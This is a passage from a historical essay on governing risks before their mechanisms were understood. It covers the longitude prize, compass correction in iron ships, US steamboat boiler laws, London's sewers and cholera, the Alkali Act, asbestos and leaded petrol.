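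Cook used the watch alongside other methods of navigation. *Chronometers, charts, charisma* (Schaffer 2014) describes how navigators on his expeditions estimated their position from speed and direction for a few days at a time, consulted the watch every few weeks, and periodically used the Moon to reset it. They could therefore detect a fault in the watch without being able to explain it.

### Had the Board moved the goal?

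Harrison thought a successful trial at sea was enough to earn the reward. The original Act promised a reward when a ship reached the West Indies with its longitude known within set limits, and his watch had done that. He said that before the Barbados voyage Lord Sandwich, who was presiding over the Board, had assured Harrison's son that nobody could take the reward away if the watch succeeded. Harrison also asked why Parliament had specified a trial at all if the commissioners could order any further trials they liked.

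The Board could point to the words "practicable and useful", since a watch that only one old man could make wasn't much use to a navy. Disclosure wasn't a new idea in 1765 either. Two years earlier, in Great Britain's *An Act for the encouragement of John Harrison*, Parliament had invited him to "publish and make known" his invention. But Harrison had the stronger argument about fairness. The commissioners turned that invitation into a condition of the reward for accuracy only after he had met the accuracy limit, through a law they had asked for. They also left open how many more watches he had to make and how they would test them.

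The Board was still right that one success didn't show that anybody could repeat it, and Harrison's pamphlet partly supports this. He complained that making more watches himself would prove only that "I, who have made one Machine, can make another like it". He was right, which is why the commissioners needed other makers, and those makers needed the explanation. The last condition was still a black-box test, since the new watches only had to keep time on trial. The explanation therefore mattered mainly for making copies, while deciding whether H4 had kept time at Barbados required a known longitude and a declared rate.

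Parliament ended the dispute in 1773 by paying Harrison itself, while K1 was still at sea with Cook. A new Act followed in 1774. It halved the rewards and set out the trials for timekeepers in great detail, according to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks. The judges had learned from H4 what an accuracy test leaves out, and they could now tell inventors this before they started. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the dispute also turned an occasional gathering of commissioners into a standing body with regular meetings and a secretary.

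### A compass that nobody could explain

H4 doesn't refute the strong precondition claim, because Harrison knew a great deal about how his watch worked. The magnetic compass is harder to reconcile with that claim. Chinese sailors were steering by it by the early twelfth century and Europeans by the end of that century, but for hundreds of years no one could correctly explain why the needle points roughly north. In 1269 the French scholar Peter Peregrinus attributed it to the heavens. In 1600 William Gilbert correctly argued that the Earth is a magnet, but he also held that the needle's deviation from true north at any given place never changes. Henry Gellibrand showed in 1635 that in London it had changed by about seven degrees in just over fifty years. Physicists didn't begin to explain the Earth's field convincingly, by currents in its molten core, until the mid-twentieth century.

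Sailors measured a compass's error by comparing the needle with the Sun or the pole star, then allowed for it. Edmond Halley made voyages in the Atlantic to record the error and published a chart of it in 1701. He also had a theory that the Earth contains a separate magnetised body turning at its own speed. Halley's theory was wrong, but captains didn't have to believe it to use the chart. The chart did need revising as the Earth's magnetic field drifted.

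All this worked because wooden ships contained fairly little iron. Matthew Flinders, surveying the Australian coast from 1801 to 1803, found that even this small amount pulled the compass needle aside, and that the error varied with the ship's heading. When shipbuilders began making whole hulls of iron, the error could reach tens of degrees. In 1838 George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, had an iron steamer, the *Rainbow*, turned through every heading at Deptford while he recorded the compass readings. He then placed magnets and pieces of soft iron near the compass to cancel the ship's pull.

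A formula that the mathematician Archibald Smith later developed shows how this works. If θ is the ship's heading, the compass error is roughly

A + B sin θ + C cos θ + D sin 2θ + E cos 2θ

The B and C terms come largely from magnetism that the hull carries, and Airy's magnets cancel them. Suppose B is 20 degrees and the other terms are zero. A ship heading east has a compass error of 20 degrees, and a magnet that pulls the needle 20 degrees the other way removes it. Now suppose the hull loses most of its magnetism at sea and B falls to 5 degrees. Without the magnet, the compass would be off by 5 degrees, but with it, the compass is off by 15 degrees in the opposite direction. Over a hundred miles, a 15-degree error takes a ship about 26 miles off course.

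William Scoresby, an Arctic whaling captain turned clergyman, warned that this could happen. His experiments had shown that hammering an iron bar helps it take up magnetism from the Earth, and that hammering it again in another position can weaken or reverse the effect. Riveters hammered an iron ship for months while it lay in one direction. After the launch it faced other directions and waves pounded it, so Scoresby expected its magnetism to change, perhaps quickly. He wanted ships to carry a second compass high on a mast, away from the hull. Airy accepted that the magnetism would change somewhat but expected the change to be gradual.

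In January 1854 the *Tayleur*, a new iron sailing ship, left Liverpool for Melbourne with about 650 people on board. Its compasses had been corrected with magnets, but at sea they gave different readings. The captain believed he was heading south down the Irish Sea, but two days out the ship struck Lambay Island, near Dublin, and more than half of those on board died. Scoresby blamed a change in the hull's magnetism, and Airy disputed this. The wreck alone wasn't enough to show who was right, because the ship also steered badly and had stiff new ropes and too few experienced sailors.

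Shipowners and scientists in Liverpool formed a Compass Committee the following year and collected readings from many iron ships. Their reports, which ran until 1861, showed that a hull's magnetism depended on the direction it faced while being built, changed considerably in its first months at sea, and then mostly settled. Scoresby had been right about new ships, but Airy's magnets could work well on older ones if somebody kept checking them. In 1856 Scoresby sailed to Australia on the iron ship *Royal Charter* and found that its magnetism changed on the way south, while the compass on the mast remained a useful check.

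Scoresby's warning is good evidence for the value of knowing a mechanism. Nobody could have learned from the records of wooden ships how an iron hull would behave on its first voyage, but experiments with hammered bars showed it. He needed to know only how iron gains and loses magnetism, and he did not know why iron or the Earth is magnetic. A defender of the strong claim could say that knowing this much of the mechanism was enough, though it was far less than a full explanation. Captains still had to compare the needle with the Sun and stars, because even a well-corrected compass could drift.

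## Did governments understand boiler explosions when they began to prevent them?

Exploding boilers killed hundreds of people on American waters in the 1820s and 1830s. Steamboat crews had no reliable way to tell whether a boiler was about to burst, and engineers and scientists disagreed about the cause of the explosions. In 1852 the U.S. Congress ordered inspectors to test the boilers of passenger steamers every year. In the same Act, Congress told them to collect evidence on "the causes of the explosion of boilers", so the legislators evidently didn't think they had the full answer.

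### How a boiler bursts

By the late 1830s, a typical boiler on the Mississippi and Ohio rivers was an iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with riveted walls a quarter of an inch thick. A boat often carried several side by side (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994). Hot gas from the furnace passed through each boiler in two large tubes called flues, with water all around them.

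Steam pressure pulls the wall of the cylinder apart. If the pressure is p, the diameter d and the thickness of the wall t, the pull on each square inch of iron is

p × d / 2t

At 110 pounds per square inch (psi), this comes to 110 × 42 / 0.5, or 9,240 pounds. Good wrought iron can take several times as much, but a bad plate or a rusted seam may not.

Low water was the other danger. Water carries heat away from the flues, and when its level drops below them, the bare iron can become red hot and lose most of its strength. The boiler may then fail at its usual pressure. The water tended to run low at landings, because the engine drove the pump that fed the boilers. When the boat stopped, the pump stopped too, but the fire kept burning. Passengers crowding to one side could also tilt the boat, draining water from the higher boilers into the lower ones. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported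 in 1840 that 19 of 23 known explosions on British steamers had happened while the vessel was stopping or just as its engines started.

The violence of these explosions puzzled people, and many, without knowing the explanation, looked for something more explosive than steam. Water under pressure can be far above its normal boiling point, and when the boiler splits, part of the water turns to steam at once. The engineering manual *Steam* quotes an estimate by a Professor Thurston that a cubic foot of hot water at 60 to 70 psi holds about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder.

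One popular theory was that hot iron split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. The theory had some basis, since red-hot iron does release hydrogen from steam, but the iron binds the oxygen that the hydrogen would need to burn. Others blamed electricity. Many engineers believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler, perhaps when someone pumped cold water into one that had overheated.

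### What the Franklin Institute found, and who read it

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, to investigate boiler explosions. Historians usually call this the first federal grant for scientific research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of physics and chemistry, led the experiments, and the Institute published its report in 1836.

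Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the two boilers that Bache's group built for its experiments, a small glass cylinder with brass ends and a larger iron one in a brick furnace, both fitted with thermometers and gauges. The researchers found that water did not split into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. When they injected water into very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water. In a quarry outside Philadelphia, they let the pressure in test boilers rise slowly until the boilers exploded, which showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden jump in pressure.

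The old worry about cold water was partly justified. Water cools hot steam, but it boils violently on hot metal. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that the chemist Walter Johnson dropped heated iron into water and found that nine pounds of red-hot iron produced about a pound of steam. An engineer who let the flues go dry therefore had reason to fear the return of water.

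Few of the people who ran boilers read any of this. The Institute's report appeared in its own journal and in only 500 separate copies. River engineers, some of whom had trained for as little as three months, knew from experience that low water and explosions went together but, according to Langlois and colleagues, did not know why. Some didn't want to read about explosions. In December 1850 the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf, and a captain moored nearby wrote that a boy had offered its engineer a pamphlet on explosions that same day, but the engineer had refused it, saying that he understood his business.

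Legislators were little better informed. In 1840 the Senate committee was still warning that foam thrown up into overheated steam would be "instantly converted into steam", though the Institute had published its evidence against this four years earlier. The Institute's findings reached a wide audience only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in his own report and had 10,000 copies printed.

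### Two laws, fourteen years apart

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, puts the dead at 81, and Langlois and colleagues at 151. That July, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety law for an industry. Twice a year, inspectors had to give an opinion on whether a boat's boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act specified no method for finding out. The owner paid each inspector five dollars per inspection, and inspectors had no other income from the work, so a strict one risked losing his customers. The Senate committee heard of inspectors who had issued certificates without going on board.

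One provision may have made explosions more likely. Congress required crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. The Senate committee objected that the escaping steam used up water while the pump was idle, which could leave the flues uncovered. The legislators understood that pressure was dangerous but overlooked that releasing steam would lower the water level.

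Another provision allowed injured passengers to sue without explaining why the boiler had failed. The courts were to treat the explosion itself as evidence of negligence until the owner showed otherwise. Few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing, and Congress dropped the provision in 1852 at the owners' request.

The 1852 Act required inspectors to test each high-pressure boiler with water at one and a half times the steam pressure it would be allowed to carry. They could not test above 165 psi, so no such boiler could legally work above 110 psi. That was the limit for a new 42-inch boiler of good quarter-inch iron, and inspectors had to rate weaker boilers lower.

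Congress also had the Treasury pay inspectors fixed salaries, and owners now paid their yearly fee to the Treasury. Engineers now needed a one-year licence, which inspectors could revoke. Boats had to have pumps that worked while the boat was standing still and could keep the water at least four inches above the flues. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach if they thought it necessary, and anyone who deliberately weighed down a valve faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison.

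### Why the water test needs little theory

In the test, an inspector fills the boiler with cold water and pumps in more until the gauge reaches the required pressure. A weak boiler leaks or splits, but it doesn't explode, because water hardly compresses and so stores little energy. The Senate committee had explained in 1840 that looking at a boiler wasn't enough, because two plates that seemed equally good could differ in strength by a factor of seven or eight, and a rivet forced into a badly aligned hole could leave a weakness that nobody could see. The water test is a black-box test, meaning that it can find such faults without the inspector knowing which of them is present.

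The test does depend on a little theory, namely that boilers usually burst because the steam is too strong for the iron. If they had been exploding because hydrogen caught fire inside them, the test would have been almost useless, since burning gas might exceed any pressure an inspector had tried. The Institute's explosions in the quarry were good evidence that steam pressure was the usual cause, but people had recommended the test long before. In 1817 a panel appointed by the city of Philadelphia failed to decide why boilers exploded, but it still proposed testing them in much the way gunmakers tested barrels, and giving each boiler two safety valves, one of them locked.

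A cold-water test can't show what a boiler will do when its flues are red hot, or how much it will rust before the next inspection. The rules about pumps and water levels addressed the first problem. They drew on some knowledge of how boilers fail, but it was enough to know that low water led to explosions, which river engineers had learned without the Institute's help.

The test also gives little information about how a boiler will hold at pressures higher than the one the inspector used. Bernhardt cites letters from 1853 reporting that boats usually ran at 175 to 200 psi and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170. Those boats ran their boilers at higher pressures than the inspectors had been allowed to use in testing them. In New York, Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that officials weren't strict enough with owners about the new Act.

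### Did the laws reduce explosions?

Langlois and colleagues estimated that the explosion rate on the western rivers fell from about 80 per billion person-miles travelled by passengers and crew in 1825 to fewer than six in 1851, before Congress passed the stronger law. Traffic grew about 36-fold over the same period. Multiplying their rates by their traffic figures gives four explosions in 1825 and ten in 1851, so newspapers had more explosions to report even as each journey became much safer.

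To separate the effect of the laws from this trend, they fitted the following equation to the 36 years from 1825 to 1860:

ln(explosion rate) = constant − 0.176 × year + 1.747 × ln(age of fleet) + 4.129 × ln(people per boat) − 1.049 × L

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and L is 1 from 1853 onwards and 0 before. Since exp(−1.049) is 0.35, the explosion rate after the 1852 Act was about 65% lower than the other terms would predict. The standard error implied by their figures gives a wide 95% range for this reduction, from roughly 34% to 81%. When they added a similar term for the 1838 Act, they found no measurable effect.

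The number of explosions also fell, from 103 in the eight years up to 1852 to 47 in the eight years after, even though people travelled over 70% more miles in the second period.

Scientists had learned most of what they knew about boilers by 1836, before Congress passed either law. If knowledge of the mechanism had been enough, the 1838 Act should have worked better. The second Act differed mainly in having a definite test, inspectors who didn't depend on the owners for their fees, and engineers who could lose their licences. The science had also spread further by then, but a statistical term for the period starting in 1850, just after the Commissioner of Patents issued his report, showed no significant effect.

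There are good reasons to treat the 65% with caution. The term for the 1852 Act also includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time, and several improvements were spreading, including glass water gauges and pumps that ran independently of the engine. It also can't show which part of the Act helped, although Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the water test. They also projected what the rate would have been if earlier patterns had continued. The actual rate was 77% below that projection in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860.

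The paper is a first draft. Its traffic figures for 1830 repeat those for 1828, and two of its tables give different figures for explosions in 1854 and 1856. More seriously, much of the data comes from Denault's 1993 doctoral thesis. According to Bernhardt, Denault concluded in the thesis that nobody could show the inspection service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries. A year later he co-authored a paper that found a large effect.

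Langlois and colleagues end by suggesting that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, but there is little support for this in their data. Their equation includes no measure of research, and the average yearly rate fell by about two-thirds between 1825–30 and 1831–35, before the Institute had published its report. The historian Louis Hunter, whom they quote, offers a more likely explanation for the early improvement. He credited anonymous mechanics and shop foremen with many small changes, such as redesigning a boiler so that a crew could clean it in three hours rather than six. These mechanics and foremen improved boilers by trial and error, much as earlier mechanics had improved the steam engine before anyone worked out thermodynamics.

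### The safety guard that engineers defeated

One part of the government's programme did come directly from the laboratory. Bache distrusted the ordinary safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high, because a boiler with bare flues can be in danger at normal pressure. He wanted a device that responded to heat. French law already required boilers to have plates made of an alloy that melted at a chosen temperature and let the steam out. But the Institute found that steam pressure squeezed out the parts of the alloy that melted first, and what was left no longer melted at the right temperature. Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a metal tube, where heat could reach it but pressure couldn't.

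Cadwallader Evans, an inventor in Pittsburgh, spent almost twenty years turning this idea into a product. When the alloy in his "safety guard" melted, the device gave an alarm. The 1852 Act required fusible alloys on high-pressure boilers without mentioning Evans, and Treasury officials used that requirement to promote his guard. By 1855 they had put it on hundreds of steamboats. They saw it as protection against careless or incompetent engineers because it worked automatically.

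The engineers called the guard a "humbug" and tampered with it. They thought it took away control of their machinery, and a boat that lost power in a strong current could hit the rocks. Bache himself had warned in 1831 that a melted plate might leave a boat helpless near a shore. By 1859 the engineers were openly rebelling, and the government prosecuted one of them in federal court for interfering with a guard. By the early 1860s the inspectors had quietly abandoned the device.

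Bernhardt concludes that the guard apparently didn't work well. The Act required the alloy on the outer boilers to melt at the temperature of steam at the highest pressure allowed, and the alloy on the inner boilers to melt at the temperature for 10 psi more. Steam is at about 344°F at 110 psi and 350°F at 120 psi, so the makers had the difficult task of controlling the melting point to within a few degrees. The Treasury had a chemist, James Booth, working on the alloy from 1854. Even a perfect guard would have been unpopular, because on a boat running at 175 psi the steam would have been more than 30 degrees above the limit, and the alarm would have gone off on an ordinary trip. Some engineers may therefore have hated the guard because it would have enforced the law, while others hated it because it failed.

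The scientists understood heat and steam better than the engineers did, and they were right that a safety valve could miss the danger from low water. The engineers knew what happened to a boat that suddenly lost power, and what crews would tolerate. Congress consulted practical engineers while preparing the 1852 Act, and some of them became inspectors under it, so some of the men who had to enforce the guard shared the objections to it. Inspectors could judge the water test for themselves, because anyone beside a boiler could see it leak, but to trust the guard they had to take a chemist's word for the temperature at which its metal would melt.

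## Have rules on industry and public health worked when the science was wrong or missing?

When a steam boiler burst, it killed people at once and the cause was obvious. Sewage, factory fumes and dust do their harm further away and often much later, so officials have had to write rules on them without knowing how people were falling ill, or sometimes from what. Two of the best-known British efforts worked anyway. London built its main sewers to get rid of bad air, which was wrongly blamed for cholera, and the sewers helped to end cholera there. The Alkali Act of 1863 removed most of the acid gas coming from soda factories, although nobody had worked out how much of it vegetation could tolerate. But British rules on asbestos and American limits on leaded petrol came decades after the first warnings.

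### Sewers built to remove a smell

For much of the nineteenth century, most doctors believed the miasma theory, which held that people caught diseases by breathing air from rotting matter. Halliday (2001), in *Death and miasma in Victorian London*, quotes a professor who wrote in 1844 that a butcher's wife grew fat from inhaling the smell of beef. There was better evidence for the theory, because death rates were higher in filthy, foul-smelling districts, and it gave reformers such as Edwin Chadwick a reason to clean them. In the 1840s and 1850s, according to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, towns banned cesspits for a time and sent their waste straight into rivers, including the Thames, from which several companies pumped London's drinking water.

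John Snow argued in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* that cholera begins in the gut and that people catch it by swallowing something earlier victims have excreted. He had published this view in 1849, and in 1854 he found a way to test it, because two water companies had laid pipes down the same streets in south London. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company took its water from the Thames at Battersea, where the river carried the city's sewage. The Lambeth Company had recently moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, above the sewage. Both companies served rich and poor, and next-door neighbours often had different suppliers.

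Snow found out which company had supplied each house where someone died. If the residents weren't sure, he could test the water for salt. That summer, Southwark and Vauxhall water, drawn at Battersea, contained nearly 40 grains to the gallon, while Lambeth water, drawn at Thames Ditton, contained less than one. In the first four weeks there were 286 deaths among the 266,516 people who drank Southwark and Vauxhall water (107 per 100,000) and 14 among the 173,748 who drank Lambeth water (8 per 100,000).

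By the last ten weeks the ratio had fallen from about thirteen to about five. Snow's theory can explain this, because people who caught cholera from the water could then pass it to neighbours who drank from the cleaner supply. Worse data may also have contributed, since local registrars had taken over the inquiry by then and couldn't identify the supplier for 601 of 3,564 deaths.

The Board of Health was not persuaded. In its report on that year's outbreak around the Broad Street pump, it wrote, "[w]e see no reason to adopt this belief" (quoted in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*). Stieva (2023), in *Public Health Interventions in Historical Perspective*, finds from the death records that removing the pump's handle, which Snow famously persuaded the parish to do, was not what ended the outbreak. The south London comparison is much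 better evidence for Snow's belief than the removal of the handle.

But officials did think dirty water was harmful. *Water Supply in Relation to Health and Disease*, a review from the period, criticizes one government investigator, Dr Sutherland, for treating it as only a "predisposing cause" of cholera. People who held that view could still want cleaner water. In 1852, Parliament had ordered the water companies to filter their supplies and stop drawing from the tidal Thames within a few years.

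In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames stank so badly that Parliament's committee rooms were usable only with deodorisers. People of all classes predicted an epidemic, according to *On the Influences of Non-Specific Emanations on the Public Health*. None came, and the physician William Budd later pointed out that fevers and diarrhoea had been unusually rare. This was good evidence against the miasma theory, but legislators were too troubled by the smell to consider it. Within weeks they had given the engineer Joseph Bazalgette the powers and money he needed. His large new sewers intercepted the old ones before they reached the river and carried the sewage miles east, into the Thames below the city.

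### The district without the sewers

When cholera returned in 1866, it killed about 5,600 Londoners, compared with about 14,000 in 1849 and 10,700 in 1853–54. Most of those who died in 1866 lived in the east, where Bazalgette's new sewers were not yet working. The outbreak looks like an experiment in which most of the city had the new sewers and one district did not.

But that district also had bad water. A speaker quoted in *Cholera* recalled sending an investigator to the waterworks, where the engineer insisted that nothing had changed. On the third day they found a record in the company's books of repairs to a large pump. It had broken down, and unfiltered water had gone straight to the affected district, starting two days before the outbreak. This is one man's recollection of his own success, but other investigators also traced the epidemic to unfiltered water from the East London Waterworks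 Company, and some customers had found eels in their pipes.

A map of the deaths cannot separate the two explanations, because the missing sewer and the bad water affected the same streets. The map is also less reliable than it looks. Stieva reports that more victims died in institutions in 1866 than in earlier epidemics, which changed the pattern of deaths across the city. The two causes probably acted together. Because the new sewer was missing, sewage from the district got into the River Lea, and water from the Lea reached people's kitchens without proper filtering.

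So the sewers and the 1852 water rules each deserve part of the credit for sparing the rest of London. Neither depended on Snow being right, and London never had another cholera epidemic.

### Five per cent of one gas

Soda makers supplied the glass, soap and textile industries with alkali. In the first stage of the usual method, the Leblanc process, they heated common salt with sulphuric acid:

2NaCl + H₂SO₄ → Na₂SO₄ + 2HCl

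Victorian alkali makers produced hydrogen chloride, then called muriatic acid gas, as a by-product of making sodium sulphate. The gas often went up the chimney and killed trees and crops for miles around. Landowners could sue, but struggled to prove whose gas had done the damage where a dozen works stood together.

A remedy had existed since 1836. Hydrogen chloride dissolves very readily in water, so the manufacturer William Gossage had sent it up a tower while water trickled down, and collected hydrochloric acid at the bottom. The Alkali Act required every works to condense at least 95% of its gas. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the minister who introduced the bill said it would not prescribe a particular process. Parliament had taken the same approach with longitude, and legislators again did not have to judge between machines. The 95% figure was based on what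 the trade had agreed it could do, not on how much gas a hawthorn hedge could survive.

Robert Angus Smith, the chemist who became the first inspector, had four assistants for the whole country. They could detect the gas by passing a sample through silver nitrate, which turns cloudy when it meets chloride. To calculate what percentage of the acid was escaping, they also needed to know the amount of acid in each cubic foot of chimney gas, the volume of gas leaving the chimney, and the total acid that the salt would have given off. Works could also reduce their emissions just for an inspector's visit. So one assistant, Alfred Fletcher, built a device that drew samples from the flue for days at a time, and the inspectors sealed it to prevent tampering, as the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate* describes.

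Smith found that 16% of the gas was commonly escaping when inspections began, and 40% at some works. Within a year the average was 1.28%. According to Hansard, Lord Derby, whose own estate had suffered, told the Lords in 1865 that the weekly escape had fallen from 4,000 tons to 43. The first figure was for liquid acid and the second for dry gas, which exaggerated the improvement about fourfold. Measured as dry gas, the escape fell from roughly 1,000 tons to 43, a cut of about 96%. The 1,000 tons was Smith's estimate, since nobody had measured the escape before.

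In this case, much of the knowledge came after the rule and as a result of it. The manufacturers had not known how much they were releasing. Smith reported that men who "imagined themselves free from all blame" were sending out several times the legal amount. A minister recalled in 1868 that some had doubted anyone could get the escape below 10% (Hansard). The owner of one large works had been paying £150 a year in damages and met the new limit by spending £300 once.

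The Act is an example of governing with partial knowledge. People understood the chemistry of the gas, but not how much damage a given amount did or how it did it. Smith's report included an experiment in which a manufacturer fed his leftover gas under a glass cover with growing flowers. The flowers stayed healthy for a fortnight, then died within two hours after a lapse in condensation too small for any other method to detect.

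This gap in knowledge soon mattered. By 1874 there were 130 to 140 alkali works, and Hansard records Lord Walsingham explaining that 1% of the gas from so many could do more harm than 5% had done when there were few. A works could also let out a great deal of gas in one hour of the night and still keep to its daily average, and one night could ruin an orchard in bloom. Parliament added a limit on concentration, one-fifth of a grain of acid in each cubic foot of chimney gas (about half a gram per cubic metre). If that had been the only limit, a factory could have met it by blowing more air up the chimney, which may be why the *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906* limits both the percentage of gas released and its concentration.

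### The gases outside the limit

Lord Ravensworth told the Lords in 1873 that the damage on Tyneside was ten times worse than before the Act, and that the Act had left the acids of sulphur, "the most injurious of all", untouched (Hansard). He was speaking for angry neighbours and gave no measurements, but Smith also thought sulphurous fumes were doing much of the remaining harm.

Walsingham explained the omission by saying that in 1863 nobody had a good enough way to condense the other gases. That was true of some of them, but a political bargain helped to keep others out of the Act. In the 1863 debate, the minister said that the fumes from making sulphuric acid and ammonia alum were not very injurious. Derby replied that the chemist Lyon Playfair had told a committee the opposite, and that witnesses had said condensers could and should deal with these fumes. The soda makers had agreed to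 help only if Parliament legislated for their trade separately.

In the Lancashire town of St Helens, the Act made another nuisance worse. Soda works there poured much of their condensed acid into the Sankey Brook. Beside the brook lay huge heaps of waste from a later stage of the Leblanc process, rich in calcium sulphide (CaS), and where the liquid draining from them met the acid it gave off hydrogen sulphide:

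CaS + 2HCl → CaCl₂ + H₂S

Hawes (1995) reports in *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* that people could smell a rotten-egg stench up to eight miles away. Inspectors could report excellent figures for the chimneys because the limit did not cover what happened to the acid afterwards.

The town's medical officer was writing reports on this gas by 1873, and there were patented ways to recover the sulphur, but the manufacturers found these methods expensive and uncertain. The manufacturers were also an important source of the town's jobs and, for years, of its mayors. In 1881 Parliament required works to keep acid and alkali waste apart, but inspectors couldn't easily tell whose decades-old heap was leaking. Hawes attributes much of the eventual improvement to the decline of the Leblanc process.

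### Asbestos and the long delay

In 1898, British factory inspectors named asbestos, which was known to injure workers' lungs, as one of the year's four most harmful dusts, according to Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001). The first regulations came in 1931. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos, the last type in use, in 1999.

Historians disagree about how much of the first delay was avoidable. *Too little too late* argues that before the late 1920s there were only isolated warnings, with no compelling medical evidence and no sustained call for rules. The industry was then small and said it was dealing with its dust. But Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, was judging his own department when he concluded in 1934 that "opportunities for discovery and prevention of asbestos disease were badly missed" (quoted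 in Gee and Greenberg, *Asbestos*).

Legge has the better case. There was no good study before the late 1920s, but the inspectors had reason to order one thirty years earlier. In 1906 a London doctor told a government committee about a patient who had died of scarred lungs after reporting that the nine others from his workroom were already dead. According to Tweedale and Hansen's *Protecting the workers*, the evidence aroused little interest. An official with a list of former employees could have begun to collect the missing knowledge.

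The Factory Department's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* drew on an investigation in 1928 and 1929. The investigators found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 workers they examined. None of the newest recruits had scarring, but most of those who had worked with asbestos for over twenty years did. The investigators examined only people still at work, so they missed those who had become too ill to continue. Factories could extract dust without knowing how asbestos fibres scar the lungs, and the report said most of the industry could install the equipment without serious difficulty, though textile mills would need to experiment.

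The 1931 rules covered certain processes in asbestos factories but left out most of the people who handled asbestos elsewhere, such as men who insulated pipes and ships. Some of the dangers were also unknown in 1931. Researchers firmly linked asbestos to lung cancer only in the 1950s, and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, in 1960. Mesothelioma typically appears decades after exposure, and even slight exposure can cause it. Gee and Greenberg describe a surgeon who died of it at 47 because he had walked through tunnels under the Middlesex Hospital where the pipe insulation was damaged. An inspector in 1931 could not have foreseen that death. The danger was clear by the 1960s, but the final ban came more than thirty years later.

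### What the leaded petrol inquiry could not see

In 1921, engineers at General Motors discovered that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and public health experts objected before the new petrol reached the pumps in 1923. Kovarik (2005) argues in *Ethyl* that the industry ignored these experts and later financed scientists willing to support it.

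Kovarik recounts elsewhere that in October 1924 the new compound, tetraethyl lead, badly poisoned some two dozen workers at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey, five of whom died. The following February, a physiology laboratory at Yale University (1925) urged the Surgeon General to appoint a commission quickly, because New York's health authorities were about to allow general sale of the compound. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that sales stopped in May and that the Surgeon General held a one-day conference where many experts warned of the risks.

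The conference led to a committee of seven scientists. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*, recall that the Surgeon General wanted an answer by 1 January if possible, which gave them about seven months. They studied some 250 men in Ohio, mainly drivers and garage workers, none of whom could have been exposed to the new petrol for more than a few years. They found no clear cases of poisoning from it and saw no good reason for a ban. They also warned that a longer period might reveal slower and less obvious disease, and asked the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed, the government did not do the long study, and for decades most of the research came from scientists paid by the industry.

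The committee's finding was accurate for the people and period it had examined, but it was a mistake to apply it to everyone else. The sample consisted of healthy adult men, and lead turned out to do the most harm to children's brains. In 1979 Herbert Needleman, co-author of the chapter on lead, reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests. By then nine-tenths of American petrol had contained lead for over forty years, so hardly any unexposed people were left for comparison.

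Regulators began to remove the lead before that study, partly out of concern about another kind of pollution, as with the sewers. New American cars from the mid-1970s had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins the converters. As refiners cut the lead in petrol by about half between 1976 and 1980, the average amount in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

### Did the successes depend on luck?

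Acid gas could kill a garden overnight and cholera could kill a person in a day, whereas asbestos and low doses of lead took years. The cases also differ in who was affected. Acid gas was killing Lord Derby's trees, and members of Parliament could smell the Thames from their seats, but the people breathing asbestos dust were mostly mill workers.

Leaded petrol helps to separate the speed of harm from the influence of its victims, because the substance, companies and officials were the same throughout. The refinery workers had little influence, but the quick deaths of a few of them stopped sales within months and led to safer methods in the factories. The slow harm to millions of children continued for half a century. Quick harm isn't always enough to prompt action, though. The smell in St Helens was obvious at once, but it lasted for years because removing it cost money, whereas condensing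 acid gas could pay for itself. Governments have sometimes acted on slow harm too, as when they agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

Being able to measure a pollutant at its source seems to matter less than one might expect. Inspectors could measure the acid in a flue, but refiners also knew exactly how much lead they put into each gallon of gasoline, and people still couldn't connect that amount with the harm. In 1858 nobody could measure whatever caused cholera, but Londoners could track the harm because the Registrar General published the number of deaths every week.

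London was still arguably lucky. People had used the miasma theory to justify flushing sewage into the Thames before they used it to justify taking the sewage away, and the first policy probably killed thousands of people. The theory gave them a reason to move filth away from where they could smell it, but not to keep it out of their drinking water. If a water company had drawn from the river beside Bazalgette's new outfalls, a believer in miasma would have had little reason to object so long as the water didn't smell.

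The success was not pure luck, because sewage causes both the smell and the infection. A wrong theory can be a useful guide where its supposed cause and the real one occur together. But people who hold the theory can't tell where the two occur separately, and they may not even collect the figures that would show them. For years the cholera statistics included each district's elevation, because miasma was supposed to collect in low places. Deaths did fall with elevation, but low-lying districts also tended to have the worst water. In 1853 William Farr, who compiled the figures and still believed in miasma, began to record where the victims got their water as well. When cholera struck east London in 1866, he blamed the water company.

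## How well did the makers of nuclear weapons understand what they had made?

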